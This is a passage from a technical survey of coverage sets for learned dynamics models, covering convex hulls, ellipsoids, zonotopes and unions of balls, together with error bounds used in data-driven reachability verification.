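Splitting the samples into clusters can also create gaps that are not in the data. With samples at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and two clusters, the hulls are the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. The states between 1 and 2 count as uncovered, although these two samples are no farther apart than any other neighboring pair. A reachable set from 0.5 to 2.5 would fail the containment test for this reason alone. The number of clusters is another parameter to choose, and the test has to handle reachable sets that spread over several hulls. Schweidtmann and colleagues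 report that an earlier method based on unions of polytopes becomes impractical when there are very many samples or dimensions.

The coverage set can also be part of the model itself. *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded* (Schweidtmann, Bongartz and Mitsos, 2022) describes models that consist of several polytopes around the data, with a separate affine function on each. The polytopes then serve as the coverage set.

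In *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)*, Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil (2026) fit a simple model at each step of an optimisation to the samples nearest the current point, and search only within the hull of those samples. This avoids a fixed division into clusters. In their illustration, the first step used 66 samples and the next two used 30 each. The local hull is smaller, but it can still include gaps in the data. With samples at 0, 1, 2, 5 and 6, the two nearest to 3.5 are 2 and 5, and their hull spans the gap between them. The method also follows a single point, whereas a reachable set may be too wide for one neighbourhood.

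### Including the outcome in the hull

*An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2025) keeps a single hull but adds the recorded outputs to the samples. For learned dynamics, each sample becomes (x_i, u_i, x_i'), and a pair (x, u) passes if (x, u, g(x, u)) lies in the hull of these extended samples. The prediction g(x, u) must therefore be a weighted average of recorded outcomes, with weights that also average the recorded states and actions to x and u.

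Their illustration uses the function (x − 1.75)², sampled at 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3, with a straight line as the learned model. The ordinary hull allows every x from 1 to 3. At x = 1, the line predicts 0.094 while the true value is 0.563. The extended hull rules out x = 1 because the recorded output there is much higher than the prediction. The smallest x it allows is 1.375, where the line's error has fallen from 0.469 to 0.141. In over 60% of 37,800 test problems, the extended hull gave a smaller prediction error than the ordinary hull.

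Any pair that passes the extended test also lies in the ordinary hull, so the extended test is at least as strict. It can reject an implausible prediction inside a hole, such as a next state far beyond all the recorded ones. But if the true dynamics have a bump in the hole and the model interpolates linearly across it, the model's predictions pass even though they are wrong.

A perfect model can also fail the extended-hull test. In the same example, the exact function gives 0.0625 at x = 2, but the lowest value in the extended hull there is 0.125, halfway along the straight line between the neighbouring samples. The exact model fails at every x except the four sampled ones, because the curve runs below the lines that join its points. If the dynamics are linear and the recordings are free of noise, the exact model passes everywhere in the ordinary hull. The extended hull in effect tests whether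 predictions between samples are close to linear interpolation, so it is a doubtful test for strongly curved dynamics. Zhu and Burer also offer a version with a margin around the hull, which the exact model would pass if the margin is wide enough.

### New samples outside the hull

The hull can also be too small. Suppose a frictionless oscillator always runs at the same energy, so its states lie on a circle. The hull of any finite number of samples is a polygon with its corners on the circle, and every new state lies outside the polygon. With 100 evenly spaced samples on a circle of radius 1, a new state is at most 0.0005 from the hull but still fails the strict test.

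In high dimensions, the convex hull of the samples can fill very little of the region they come from, even when that region is solid. Suppose N samples z_i lie in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, centred at the origin. If z is in their hull, then z·z is a weighted average of the products z·z_i, so at least one sample has z·z_i ≥ z·z. This places z in the ball whose diameter is the line from the origin to z_i. That ball has a radius of at most 1/2, so it has at most 1/2^d of the volume of the large ball. The hull lies inside N such balls and therefore fills at most a fraction N/2^d of the large ball. If a new sample is drawn uniformly from the large ball, the probability that it falls in the hull is also at most N/2^d.

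In 12 dimensions, with nine million samples as for the quadrotor, the upper bound on the probability that a new sample falls inside the hull is above 1, so it is uninformative. If the model takes three past steps as input, the input has 36 dimensions and the bound drops to 0.00013. At least 99.98% of new samples would fall outside the hull, even though they come from the same distribution as the training data. For half of them to fall inside, the engineer would need at least 34 billion training samples.

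By the same bound, each of the N samples has at most about an N/2^d chance of lying in the hull of the others, so the expected number that do is at most about N²/2^d. When N is far below a threshold of 2^(d/2), every sample is almost certainly a vertex. Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 that this threshold is correct up to a power of d, and that somewhat above it, at least one sample almost certainly lies inside the hull of the rest. In 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 10^15 samples. According to Zhu and Burer's summary, Balestriero and colleagues (2021) argue that a new sample almost never lies in the hull in around 100 or more dimensions.

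The convex hull of samples from a thin ellipsoid excludes just as many new samples as the hull of samples from a ball, because stretching or squashing the space does not change which points lie in a hull. The strong correlation within histories therefore reduces the number of excluded samples only if the samples lie exactly in a flat subspace, in which case d is the dimension of that subspace.

The hull also covers the part of the ball with the least data. In the 36-dimensional ball, the hull of nine million uniform samples extends at most about 0.72 from the centre in a typical direction, and fewer than 100 of the samples lie that close to the centre. The test would therefore accept a reachable set near the centre with hardly any data around it, and reject one that stayed where most of the samples are.

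Failure to stay inside the convex hull is weak evidence against the model. Maragno and colleagues interpret the work of Balestriero and colleagues as showing that, in high dimensions, models that predict well typically do so at points outside the hull.

### Padding the hull

Maragno and colleagues enlarge the hull. They accept a point z if z + s is in the hull for some shift s of length at most ε. This adds d unknowns and one constraint to the membership test. The test remains a linear program if the length of s is the largest or the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. With Euclidean length, it becomes a second-order cone program, which is still convex.

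The extra region is described as balls around the samples, but the formula pads the entire hull. With samples only at (0, 0) and (10, 0), the point (5, ε) passes although the nearest sample is more than 5 away. Padding therefore doesn't exclude holes in the data, and it also extends the hull beyond its long empty faces. It makes the test depend on units again, because ε is a distance. In the 36-dimensional example, ε would have to be about a quarter of the ball's radius for a typical new sample to pass.

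In these experiments, ε is a tuning choice. Maragno and colleagues tried values up to 0.8 in a simplified food-aid problem that required a palatability score of at least 0.5. The true score stayed near 0.5 for ε below 0.25, so this model extrapolated well over that distance. Zhu and Burer padded their extended hull by 5% and 10% of the width of the search region, and the prediction error usually rose with the padding. In a pricing problem, both paddings were so wide that the errors were the same as with a simple box.

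A sampling theorem can give ε a firmer basis. Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, estimate a reachable set by drawing M random inputs from a set X, applying a function f to each, and padding the hull of the outputs by ε. They make two main assumptions:

- f is Lipschitz with constant L, so two outputs are at most L times as far apart as their inputs.
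- The inputs are independent draws from a distribution that gives every ball of radius ε/(2L) centred on the boundary of X a probability of at least Λ.

Let D be the number of such balls needed to cover the boundary. Then, with probability at least 1 − D(1 − Λ)^M, the padded hull contains every possible output, and the unpadded hull is within ε of the hull of all possible outputs.

The aim is to leave no part of the boundary far from a sample. For example, suppose X is a square with sides of 0.5, L = 1 and ε = 0.02, and the samples are drawn uniformly from the square's boundary. The boundary is 2 units long, so 100 balls of radius 0.01 cover it, and each draw has at least a 1% chance of landing in any given ball. With 1,400 draws, the chance that any ball stays empty is at most 100 × 0.99^1400, or about 0.00008. If every ball contains a sample, every point of the boundary is within 0.02 of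 one. Lew and colleagues also arrive at 1,400 samples for a failure probability of at most 0.0001 when they verify a small neural-network controller with the same ε and L.

Sampling the boundary is enough only when the extreme outputs come from boundary inputs. For example, x² on the interval [−1, 1] is smallest at 0, so sampling only near the two ends would miss the minimum. This problem does not arise for a coverage set, because the samples themselves are the points of interest. In that case f is the identity, L is 1, and X is the region of states and actions from which the engineer draws the samples.

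The padded hull is sure to contain X, as a reachable set should, but it may extend up to ε beyond X, which makes it unsafe as a measure of coverage. If X is convex, the unpadded hull is safe because it stays inside X, and the theorem guarantees that any part of X it misses lies within ε of it. Padding is justified if the engineer also has grounds to trust the model up to ε outside X, such as a bound on how fast its error grows. If X has a notch or a hole, neither hull is safe, because the theorem applies only to the convex hull of X, which fills in the gap.

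The assumptions also exclude much of the data that engineers have. Successive states of one trajectory are not independent draws, and an engineer who records a plant in operation usually does not know the distribution of its states. Even with ideal sampling, the number of samples the theorem requires grows very fast with dimension. For uniform draws from a ball of radius 1 in 12 dimensions, with padding ε = 0.1, a ball of radius 0.05 centered on the boundary has a probability of about 10^−16. The theorem would require more than 10^17 samples, so it cannot justify a padding that small for a 12-dimensional system such as the quadrotor.

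## Fitted ellipsoids and zonotopes

The description of a convex hull can grow with every sample, because each new extreme sample adds a corner. An ellipsoid, or a zonotope with a fixed number of generators, takes the same amount of storage however many samples it is fitted to. In the quadrotor's 12-dimensional space, an ellipsoid is stored as 90 numbers, whether it summarises a thousand samples or nine million. But the engineer picks the kind of shape in advance, and if the data have a different shape, the fitted set includes regions with no data.

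The strip around u = −0.5x, which a noisy controller filled with samples, is a good test case because its exact area is known to be 0.4. Unless stated otherwise, the samples below fill the strip evenly and include its four corners.

### Ellipsoids from the covariance matrix

The quickest ellipsoid to fit uses the sample mean c and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The Mahalanobis distance from c to a point z measures distance relative to the spread of the data in each direction, and its square is (z − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − c). The ellipsoid contains all points within a threshold distance, which the engineer raises until the ellipsoid encloses every sample or a chosen share of them.

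In the strip, the four corners have the largest squared distance, 6, and the ellipse with that threshold has an area of 0.63.

This fit depends on both the region the samples fill and where they are dense. A system that settles at zero produces mostly samples near x = 0. If that cuts the variance of x to a tenth, and the corners are still in the dataset, the ellipse's area rises to 1.09. At x = 0, the ellipse then includes actions up to 0.33 in either direction, although the sampled actions there reach only 0.1.

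Suppose one of 1,000 samples is a faulty recording, with an action of 1 at state 0. This outlier barely affects the covariance, and an ellipse that encloses only the other 999 samples has an area of 0.64. To enclose the outlier as well, the ellipse has to grow by the same factor in every direction, which increases its area to 27.5 and extends it to states from −8.8 to 8.8.

### The ellipsoid of minimum volume

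Instead of deriving the proportions from the covariance, one can search for the smallest ellipsoid that encloses all the samples. It is unique unless the samples lie in a flat subspace, and Dabbene and Henrion (2018), in *Minimum volume semialgebraic sets for robust estimation*, call it the Löwner–John ellipsoid. *Projections onto Spectral Matrix Cones* (2025) states the problem for an ellipsoid centred at the origin:

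minimise −log det W, subject to z_iᵀ W z_i ≤ 1 for every sample z_i.

The ellipsoid is the set of z with zᵀ W z ≤ 1. Its volume is proportional to 1/√(det W), so the smallest ellipsoid is found by maximising log det W. This problem is convex, and each sample adds one linear constraint on the entries of W. If the centre is free, one appends a 1 to every sample, solves the problem in d + 1 dimensions, and slices the result where the last coordinate equals 1. The solver in *Projections onto Spectral Matrix Cones* handles the log-determinant directly and was on average 20.7 times faster on this problem than the general solver SCS.

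Khachiyan's algorithm solves the same problem without a general solver. It gives each sample a weight w_i, with the weights summing to 1, and repeats these steps:

1. Compute M, the sum of w_i z_i z_iᵀ over all samples.
2. Compute κ_i = z_iᵀ M⁻¹ z_i for every sample. The current ellipsoid is the set of z with zᵀ M⁻¹ z ≤ d, so a sample lies outside it if κ_i > d.
3. Stop if no κ_i exceeds d by more than a small tolerance.
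4. Otherwise, take the sample with the largest κ, scale all weights by 1 − λ, and add λ to that sample's weight, where λ = (κ − d)/(d(κ − 1)).

This step size puts the chosen sample on the boundary of the next ellipsoid, according to *Global linear convergent algorithm to compute the minimum volume enclosing ellipsoid* (2017). The algorithm starts with equal weights, so if the data are centred at the origin, M is initially the covariance matrix and the first ellipsoid is the covariance ellipsoid. The algorithm then shifts weight to the extreme samples. In the strip, a corner starts with κ = 6 while d = 2, so the first step gives that corner 40% of the total weight. At the optimum, only samples on the boundary have any weight.

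*Ellipsoidal Rounding for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Under Noisy Separability* (2013) describes the algorithm as a conditional gradient method whose number of iterations grows polynomially. Each iteration goes through all the samples. For very large datasets, *Efficient Data-Driven Leverage Score Sampling Algorithm for the Minimum Volume Covering Ellipsoid* (2024) proposes using a subset of the samples chosen by leverage scores. With equal weights, a sample's leverage score is κ_i divided by the number of samples.

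For the evenly filled strip, the minimum-area ellipse is the same as the covariance ellipse, with an area of 0.63. It does not change when most samples crowd around x = 0, because interior samples have no effect on it. With the outlier, its area grows about fourfold, to 2.66, while the covariance ellipse grows 44-fold. The minimum-area ellipse has to reach the faulty point but can stay narrow in other directions.

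The choice of units doesn't matter either. *Sparse Spectrahedral Shadows for State Estimation and Reachability Analysis* (2025) relies on the fact that minimum-volume enclosing sets are affinely invariant, which means that stretching or shearing the data stretches or shears the smallest set in the same way.

If the controller adds no disturbance, all samples lie on a line and enclosing ellipses can be arbitrarily thin, so the minimum-volume problem has no solution. The engineer has to either fit the ellipsoid within the line or choose a minimum thickness, which the data do not determine.

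An enclosing ellipsoid is unsafe as a coverage set because it can include regions without data. By a theorem of Fritz John, shrinking the minimum-volume ellipsoid towards its centre by a factor of d, in d dimensions, makes it fit inside the convex hull of the samples. A factor of √d is enough if the hull is centrally symmetric (unchanged by reflection through its centre). For the strip, dividing the ellipse's axes by √2 gives an ellipse of area 0.31 that lies wholly inside the data. The shrunken ellipsoid is safe only if the data leave no gaps in the hull.

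### Rotated boxes from principal components

The simplest fitted zonotope is a box whose axes follow the data. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer-Enhanced Data-Driven Output Reachability with Conformal Coverage Guarantees*, use one to summarise the first outputs of 500 recorded trajectories. They construct it as follows:

1. The centre c is the mean of the samples.
2. Subtract c from every sample, stack the results as the rows of a matrix, and compute its singular value decomposition. The right singular vectors v_1, …, v_d are perpendicular unit vectors, ordered from the direction in which the data vary most to the one in which they vary least.
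3. For each direction, find the largest projection of any sample, ρ_j = max_i |v_jᵀ(z_i − c)|.
4. Use ρ_1 v_1, …, ρ_d v_d as the generators.

Every sample lies inside the zonotope because its coefficient on generator j is v_jᵀ(z_i − c)/ρ_j, which the choice of ρ_j keeps between −1 and 1. If every sample's projection onto v_j is zero, generator j is also zero, so the method still works when the samples lie on a line.

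For the strip, the largest projection is 1.163 along the first direction, (0.893, −0.450), and 0.093 along the second, (0.450, 0.893). The rectangle has an area of 4 × 1.163 × 0.093, or about 0.43, compared with 2.4 for the axis-aligned box. This is slightly more than the strip's area of 0.4 because the strip has slanted ends.

*Guaranteed prediction sets for functional surrogate models* (Gray, Gopakumar and colleagues, 2025) also rotates the data to their principal directions, but then takes the smallest and largest values along each direction. This puts the centre halfway between the extremes, which gives a tighter set for lopsided data. If the samples are 0, 1, 2 and 9, the mean is 3 and the largest distance from it is 6, so the mean-centred interval runs from −3 to 9, while the midpoint-centred one runs from 0 to 9. With the outlier in the strip, the mean-centred rectangle has an area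 of 4.15 and the midpoint-centred one has an area of 2.29.

Principal directions depend on units. If the engineer records the action in hundredths of the old unit, the rectangle around the same strip has an area of 0.55 in the old units. The directions can also be arbitrary. Samples that fill a square evenly vary by the same amount in every direction, so random noise determines the box's orientation, and a box turned by 45 degrees has twice the area of the square.

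Both versions take little computation, even in high dimensions. For a model with 1,024 outputs, Gray and colleagues fitted a 32-dimensional rotated box to the most important directions of the model's errors and put a plain bounding box around the rest.

### More generators

The generators of a zonotope need not be perpendicular. A zonotope centred at the origin with generators (1, −0.5) and (0, 0.1) reproduces the strip exactly, with an area of 0.4. The first generator follows the old controller, and the second represents the disturbance. An engineer who knows how the data arose can often choose these directions in advance, so the fit only has to determine each generator's length.

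Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, fit zonotopes to measurements in this way. They keep a template of generators g_1, …, g_p and find a scaling α_k for each of them. Applied directly to samples, the method becomes a linear program: find a centre c, scalings α_k and coefficients β_ik that minimise the size of the zonotope, such that

z_i = c + β_i1 g_1 + … + β_ip g_p and |β_ik| ≤ α_k, for every sample i and generator k.

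This form needs p coefficients for each sample. With 24 generators and the quadrotor's nine million samples, this means 216 million unknowns. Lützow and Althoff also give a half-space version. Scaling the generators does not rotate the zonotope's faces, so each face needs a constraint only for its most extreme sample, and the number of constraints no longer depends on the number of samples. But 24 generators in 12 dimensions can produce about five million faces.

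The fitted zonotope can depend on how size is measured. Lützow and Althoff minimise the interval norm, the sum of the absolute values of all the generators' entries, which is half the sum of the widths of the zonotope's bounding box. This norm is 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6 for the strip's exact zonotope and also 1.6 for the axis-aligned box with generators (1, 0) and (0, 0.6). If the template contains both axis directions as well as (1, −0.5), the program can therefore return the box, of area 2.4, as an optimal fit. Minimising the total length of the generators avoids this, because the total length is 1.22 for the exact zonotope and 1.6 for the box. In the plane, the total length is a quarter of the perimeter, so every other zonotope that encloses the strip has a greater total length.

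Volume would be the natural measure of a zonotope's size, but computing it requires summing one determinant for every choice of d generators, which means 2.7 million determinants for 24 generators in 12 dimensions. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski et al., 2024) instead uses the geometric mean of the scalings to find the largest zonotope of actions that keeps a system within a safe set. This is an inner fit, which is also the safe choice for a coverage set, but it requires a known region to stay inside, and samples alone do not define one.

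### Starting from the convex hull

When the engineer has no template, the directions can come from the hull of the samples. Gray and colleagues compute this hull, use the normals of its faces as the directions, and solve a linear program of the same form for its vertices, minimising the total length.

Using the normals of the sides as generator directions can give a poor fit for slanted data. The strip's sides have normals along (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), and the smallest zonotope around the strip with generators in those directions has an area of 3.12, which is larger than the axis-aligned box. Using the edge directions, (1, −0.5) and (0, 1), gives an area of exactly 0.4. For a rectangle, the normals and edges have the same directions. The poor fit on slanted data may partly explain why the hull-based zonotope was larger than the rotated box on four of the five datasets tested, which had 2 to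 18 dimensions.

*On Finding the Closest Zonotope to a Polytope in Hausdorff Distance* (2024) also starts from a polytope, but searches for the zonotope that minimises the largest gap between the two sets. The search can get stuck in a local minimum. The closest zonotope may also extend beyond the polytope in some places and fall short of it in others, making it neither an outer nor an inner approximation.

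The areas for the strip, with and without the faulty sample at (0, 1), are:

| Set around the samples | Strip only | With the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.40 | 1.30 |
| Zonotope along (1, −0.5) and (0, 1) | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| Principal-component rectangle, centred at the mean | 0.43 | 4.15 |
| Minimum-area ellipse | 0.63 | 2.66 |
| Covariance ellipse, scaled to hold all samples | 0.63 | 27.5 |
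| Axis-aligned box | 2.40 | 3.20 |

### Empty space in high dimensions

An ellipse around the strip includes a modest amount of extra space, but the excess grows quickly with dimension. The smallest ellipsoid around a cube is the ball through its corners, which has 1.57 times the cube's volume in 2 dimensions, about 249 times in 10, and about 973 times in 12. These ratios also hold for any stretched or sheared cube, including the 12-dimensional one made of six independent copies of the strip. John's safe version is too small instead. In 10 dimensions, the shrunken ellipsoid fills only 0.25% of the cube.

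Boxes fit round data just as poorly. In 10 dimensions, the smallest box around a ball has 402 times the ball's volume. The better shape therefore depends on how the data arose. Independent disturbances with hard limits fill a roughly box-shaped region, whereas sums of many small effects produce a roughly ellipsoidal cloud.

Gray and colleagues compared the shapes on prediction errors, adjusting each set to hold about 90% of new errors. The covariance ellipsoid was smaller than both kinds of zonotope on four of the five datasets with 2 to 18 dimensions. The rotated box had about 1,900 times the ellipsoid's volume on a 4-dimensional dataset and about 42,000 times on an 18-dimensional one. In 4 dimensions, geometry alone accounts for a factor of only about 3. Much of the rest probably comes from extreme samples, which determine the box's proportions, whereas the covariance determines the ellipsoid's.

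### Central symmetry

The main limitation of both shapes is their central symmetry. If a set centered at c contains z, it also contains the mirror image 2c − z, whether or not there are data near that point.

Suppose the state x ranges from 0 to 1 and a valve's opening u ranges from 0 to x. The samples (x, u) fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) and an area of 0.5. Any centrally symmetric convex set containing this triangle has at least twice its area. Every zonotope is centrally symmetric, so adding generators cannot reduce the area below this minimum. The unit square achieves the minimum, but it includes the point (0, 1), a fully open valve at state 0, where the valve is always closed in the samples. The smallest ellipse containing the triangle has 2.4 times its area.

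In three or more dimensions, a centrally symmetric polytope is not always a zonotope. According to *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024), all its two-dimensional faces must also be centrally symmetric. An octahedron is centrally symmetric as a whole, but its faces are triangles, so no zonotope can match it exactly.

### Trimming outliers

The samples at the edge of the data determine the size of an enclosing set, so leaving out a few of them can shrink it considerably. In the table, removing one faulty recording reduces the area of the smallest enclosing ellipse from 2.66 to 0.63. Trimming also helps when every sample is valid, because an ellipse must be much larger to include the corners of the data. Leaving out the most distant 5% of the samples reduces the area of the ellipse around the strip from 0.63 to 0.45 and raises the share of it that holds data from 64% to 84%. In 12 dimensions, an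 ellipsoid that encloses a whole cube has 973 times the cube's volume, while one that leaves out 5% of the cube has about 12 times.

Finding the best samples to remove is a combinatorial problem, as *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out for zonotopes. There are about 10^23 ways to choose 10 samples out of 1,000. The paper gives three faster methods, all of which produced significantly smaller sets than a simple rule that ignores the zonotope's shape. Removing a sample can change a minimum-volume ellipsoid only if the sample lies on its boundary, so one can remove a boundary sample, refit the ellipsoid and repeat.

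Trimming does not show that the removed samples are faulty. If the engineer has separate evidence that a recording is wrong, they should also remove it from the training data and retrain the model. If the removed samples are merely rare, the model has still learned from them and may be accurate there. The coverage set nevertheless excludes those points, so a reachable set that passes through them causes a false alarm.

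A set that contains 95% of the samples used to fit it may contain less than 95% of new ones, because it was fitted to those particular samples. Conformal prediction corrects for this with held-out data. The engineer fits the shape to one part of the data and computes, for each of n held-out samples, how far the shape must grow to include it. The engineer then sorts these values in increasing order and grows the shape by the one at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The resulting set contains a new sample with probability at least 1 − δ. Zhang and colleagues use n = 200 and δ = 0.05, which selects the 191st value, so the nine most extreme held-out samples may fall outside the set.

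Gray and colleagues instead start with a zonotope that encloses all the samples and shrink it towards a point deep inside the data, which need not be the zonotope's centre. For lopsided data, this keeps the shrunken zonotopes where the samples are dense.

The probability holds only if the held-out and new samples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Successive states of one trajectory are not exchangeable, so Zhang and colleagues calibrate each time step with one value per trajectory, which requires only whole trajectories to be exchangeable. They also give a version that scores each trajectory by its worst step, so that the probability applies to all steps together. A new controller also violates exchangeability, because it visits different state-action pairs.

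Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee limits only how much of the data falls outside the set, while a containment test depends on how much empty space is inside it. For example, the axis-aligned box around the strip contains every future sample from the old controller, so it satisfies the guarantee for any δ, even though five sixths of the box is empty.

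## Unions of balls and boxes around the samples

A hull, an ellipsoid or a zonotope includes everything between the samples, with or without data there. A union of neighbourhoods includes only what lies near some sample. For a radius r, the coverage set is

C_r = all points z with ‖z − z_i‖ ≤ r for at least one sample z_i.

A point is in the union if its nearest sample is within distance r. The union can have notches, holes and separate pieces. If dense samples fill the L-shaped region from earlier and r = 0.1, the union extends 0.1 past the inner edges and covers 19% of the notch, while the convex hull covers half of it.

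The norm ‖·‖ determines the shape of each neighbourhood. Euclidean distance gives balls, while the largest difference in any coordinate gives cubes with sides of 2r. Dividing each coordinate's difference by its own scale first turns the cubes into boxes. Boxes suit tools that work with linear inequalities, since 2d inequalities are enough to describe each box. But the corners of a cube are r√d from its centre, so a cube is much larger than the ball it encloses, by a factor of about 3,000 in 12 dimensions. If an engineer has grounds to trust the model within a Euclidean distance r but wants boxes, they have to use the largest cube that fits inside the ball, which in 12 dimensions has about a thousandth of the ball's volume.

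Statisticians call this union the Devroye–Wise estimator. In *Detection of Abnormal Behavior Via Nonparametric Estimation of the Support*, Devroye and Wise (1980) used it to estimate a distribution's support, roughly the region where samples can occur, so that an observation outside the region counts as abnormal. *A fully data-driven method for estimating the shape of a point cloud* (2014) also credits Chevalier (1976) with the idea, and says the estimator's main disadvantage is that the radius is unknown.

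### Islands and gaps

If r is too small, the union breaks up into separate pieces around single samples. If r is too large, the union fills gaps that should be left open.

Statistical theory describes how r should shrink as the number of samples N grows. According to *Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds* (2021), the share of the distribution that the union misses tends to zero in probability if r shrinks more slowly than N^(−1/d), and almost surely if it shrinks more slowly than (log N / N)^(1/d). The first rate is the spacing of a regular grid with N points. The logarithm in the second accounts for the uneven spacing of random samples. For example, 1,000 random samples between 0 and 1 are 0.001 apart on average, but the largest gap is typically about 0.0075, so to cover the interval r must be more than seven times as large as for evenly spaced samples. These rates do not determine r for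 a given dataset, but they imply that halving r requires about 2^d times as many samples, or 4,096 times as many in 12 dimensions.

Chou and colleagues begin with the smallest radius r for which linking every pair of samples at most r apart connects all the samples. For samples at 0, 1, 2, 5 and 6, this radius is 3. Balls of radius 1.5 around these samples already form a connected union, so the linking rule gives twice the radius needed for connection. The larger radius is reasonable for planning, because a robot that drifts from its plan would have little room where two balls barely touch. A single distant sample can inflate the radius, so Chou and colleagues suggest filtering out such samples first.

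A connected union can still have holes, for example when the samples form a ring. *Detection of low dimensionality and data denoising via set estimation techniques* (2017) gives a criterion for finding them. The Voronoi cell of a sample contains all points at least as close to that sample as to any other. The ball around a sample forms part of the union's boundary exactly when the sample's cell reaches a distance of r or more from the sample. If this happens deep inside the data, there is a hole nearby. But according to *Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds*, finding boundary points from the union is probably not computationally tractable in higher dimensions.

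The union's edge is also bumpy. *Estimation of surface area* (2020) notes that the union converges to the right region, but that the number of pieces into which it cuts a straight line does not, in general, converge to the correct number. A reachable set that runs along the edge of the data may therefore leave and re-enter the union several times.

Outliers distort the union less than they distort the other shapes. The faulty recording at (0, 1) added 0.9 to the area of the strip's convex hull, but with r = 0.05 it adds only a separate disc of area 0.008 to the union. An engineer can remove that disc by placing balls only around samples that have enough neighbours within r. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN selects its core samples in this way. *DBSCAN* (2017) proves that, with suitable settings and under simplifying assumptions, the union of balls around these samples is an optimal estimate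 of the high-density region.

### The trusted domain

The statistical results concern where samples occur, while the engineer needs to know where the model is accurate. Knuth and colleagues connect the two with a bound on the model's error. Let z be any state-action pair and z_i a sample. The error at z can exceed the error at z_i only by as much as the error changes between the two points. If L is a Lipschitz constant of the error f − g, meaning that the error changes by at most L per unit of distance, the triangle inequality gives

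‖f(z) − g(z)‖ ≤ L‖z − z_i‖ + ‖f(z_i) − g(z_i)‖.

The last term is the training error at z_i, which the engineer can compute from the recording. L describes the error, not the dynamics, so it can be small even when f is steep if g is equally steep.

To get one number for a whole domain D, Knuth and colleagues use the dispersion b, the largest distance from any point of D to its nearest sample, and the largest training error e on the samples in D. Everywhere in D, the error is then at most

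ε = L b + e.

They illustrate this by fitting a straight line to a curved function of one state, with no action, on the interval from −1 to 2. With L = 0.1919, b = 0.3633 and e = 0.1161, the bound is ε = Lb + e = 0.0697 + 0.1161 = 0.1858, which matches their 0.1859 up to rounding. The training error e makes up more than half of the bound. More samples would shrink b, but ε could not fall below 0.1161 unless a better model reduced e.

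The error bound can also make it acceptable for the union to be too large. *Data-driven reachability analysis of Lipschitz nonlinear systems via support vector data description*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, describes how to sample a reachable set densely and enlarge the samples by the covering radius to get an outer approximation. The excess is harmless in a reachable set but not in a coverage set without an error bound, and balls around the outermost samples always extend beyond the region the samples came from. With the bound, ε also applies to the parts of D outside that region, provided that L is valid there.

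### Selecting the radius

The radius determines D, but L, b and e all depend on D, so Knuth and colleagues search for r in a loop:

1. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the training errors. Discard every sample with an error above μ + aσ, where the engineer picks a, and start with r = μ + aσ.
2. Let D be the union of the radius-r balls around the remaining samples.
3. Estimate L over D and compute ε.
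4. If L is 1 or more, stop and report failure. If r > ε, accept r. Otherwise, set r slightly above ε and return to step 2.

The first step removes places where the model fits poorly, even if the recordings there are correct. This lowers e but also shrinks D. Knuth and colleagues tune a by trial and error, using a = 3 for a system with two states and a = 6 for the quadrotor.

The loop requires r > ε because each ball must have room for the model's error. No point of D is farther than r from a sample, so b ≤ r and ε ≤ L r + e. It is therefore enough that r > L r + e, which for L < 1 means

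r > e/(1 − L).

In the one-dimensional example, this threshold is 0.1161/0.8081, or 0.144. Suppose L and e stay fixed, b equals r, and the loop starts at r = 0.116 and sets r to ε + 0.01 whenever the check fails. The first ε is 0.138, which is larger than r, so r becomes 0.148. The next ε is 0.145, which is smaller than r, so the loop accepts. If L were 1 or more, each increase in r could raise the error bound by at least as much, and r might never reach it.

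The loop does not check for islands or holes. It returns a minimum radius, and the engineer may choose a larger one after re-estimating L on the larger domain.

### Keeping the true system inside

Even if the predicted next state is in D, the true state may be up to ε away and outside D. Knuth and colleagues therefore plan within a shrunken domain D_ε, which contains the points of D that are at least ε from everything outside D. If the predicted state and planned action together lie in D_ε, the true state and the same action together lie in D. A feedback correction also changes the action, so Chou and colleagues include a bound on the correction in their margin.

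An exact test for D_ε must check whether several balls together cover a ball of radius ε around the query, which is difficult in general. Knuth and colleagues use a simpler sufficient test, which passes if some sample lies within r − ε of the query, because that sample's ball then contains the whole ε-ball. With r = 0.3633 in the one-dimensional example, the nearest sample would have to be within 0.177 of the query.

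The simple test can reject points deep inside D. Suppose the samples are at 0, 1 and 2, with r = 0.6 and ε = 0.2. The union is the interval from −0.6 to 2.6, and the point 0.5 is more than a unit from either end. But it fails the test because its nearest samples are 0.5 away and the test allows only r − ε = 0.4. The points that pass form three separate intervals, one around each sample. A planner can avoid the wrongly rejected points if there is another path, but a verifier cannot, because the controller has already determined the path.

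In reachability analysis, the verifier can add the margin to the reachable set instead. If the state-action reachable set at step 0 lies inside D, every true next state is within ε of its prediction, so enlarging the computed R_1 by ε in every direction gives a set that contains the true states. The verifier pairs each state in this enlarged set with its action, tests the pairs against D, and continues from the enlarged set. If every test passes, the enlarged sets contain the real system's trajectory, not only the model's, for the whole horizon.

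With an error bound of 0.1, the reachable sets for the model x + u under the controller u = −0.5x, starting from states between −1 and 1, extend to ±0.6, ±0.4 and ±0.3 over the first three steps. They never shrink below ±0.2, whereas the model without this error predicts convergence to zero. If the closed loop expands differences between states, the error margins accumulate and the enlarged set may soon leave D.

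### A bound that varies with position

A single ε charges every point for the worst gap and the worst training error in D. Chou and colleagues apply the inequality to every sample and keep the best result:

‖f(z) − g(z)‖ ≤ min over i of (L‖z − z_i‖ + e_i),

where e_i is the training error at sample i. Suppose L = 0.2, and the samples at 0 and 1 have errors of 0.01 and 0.1. At z = 0.6, the sample at 0 gives a bound of 0.13 and the nearer sample at 1 gives 0.18. The nearest sample is therefore not always the most useful. The uniform bound on the interval between them would be 0.2.

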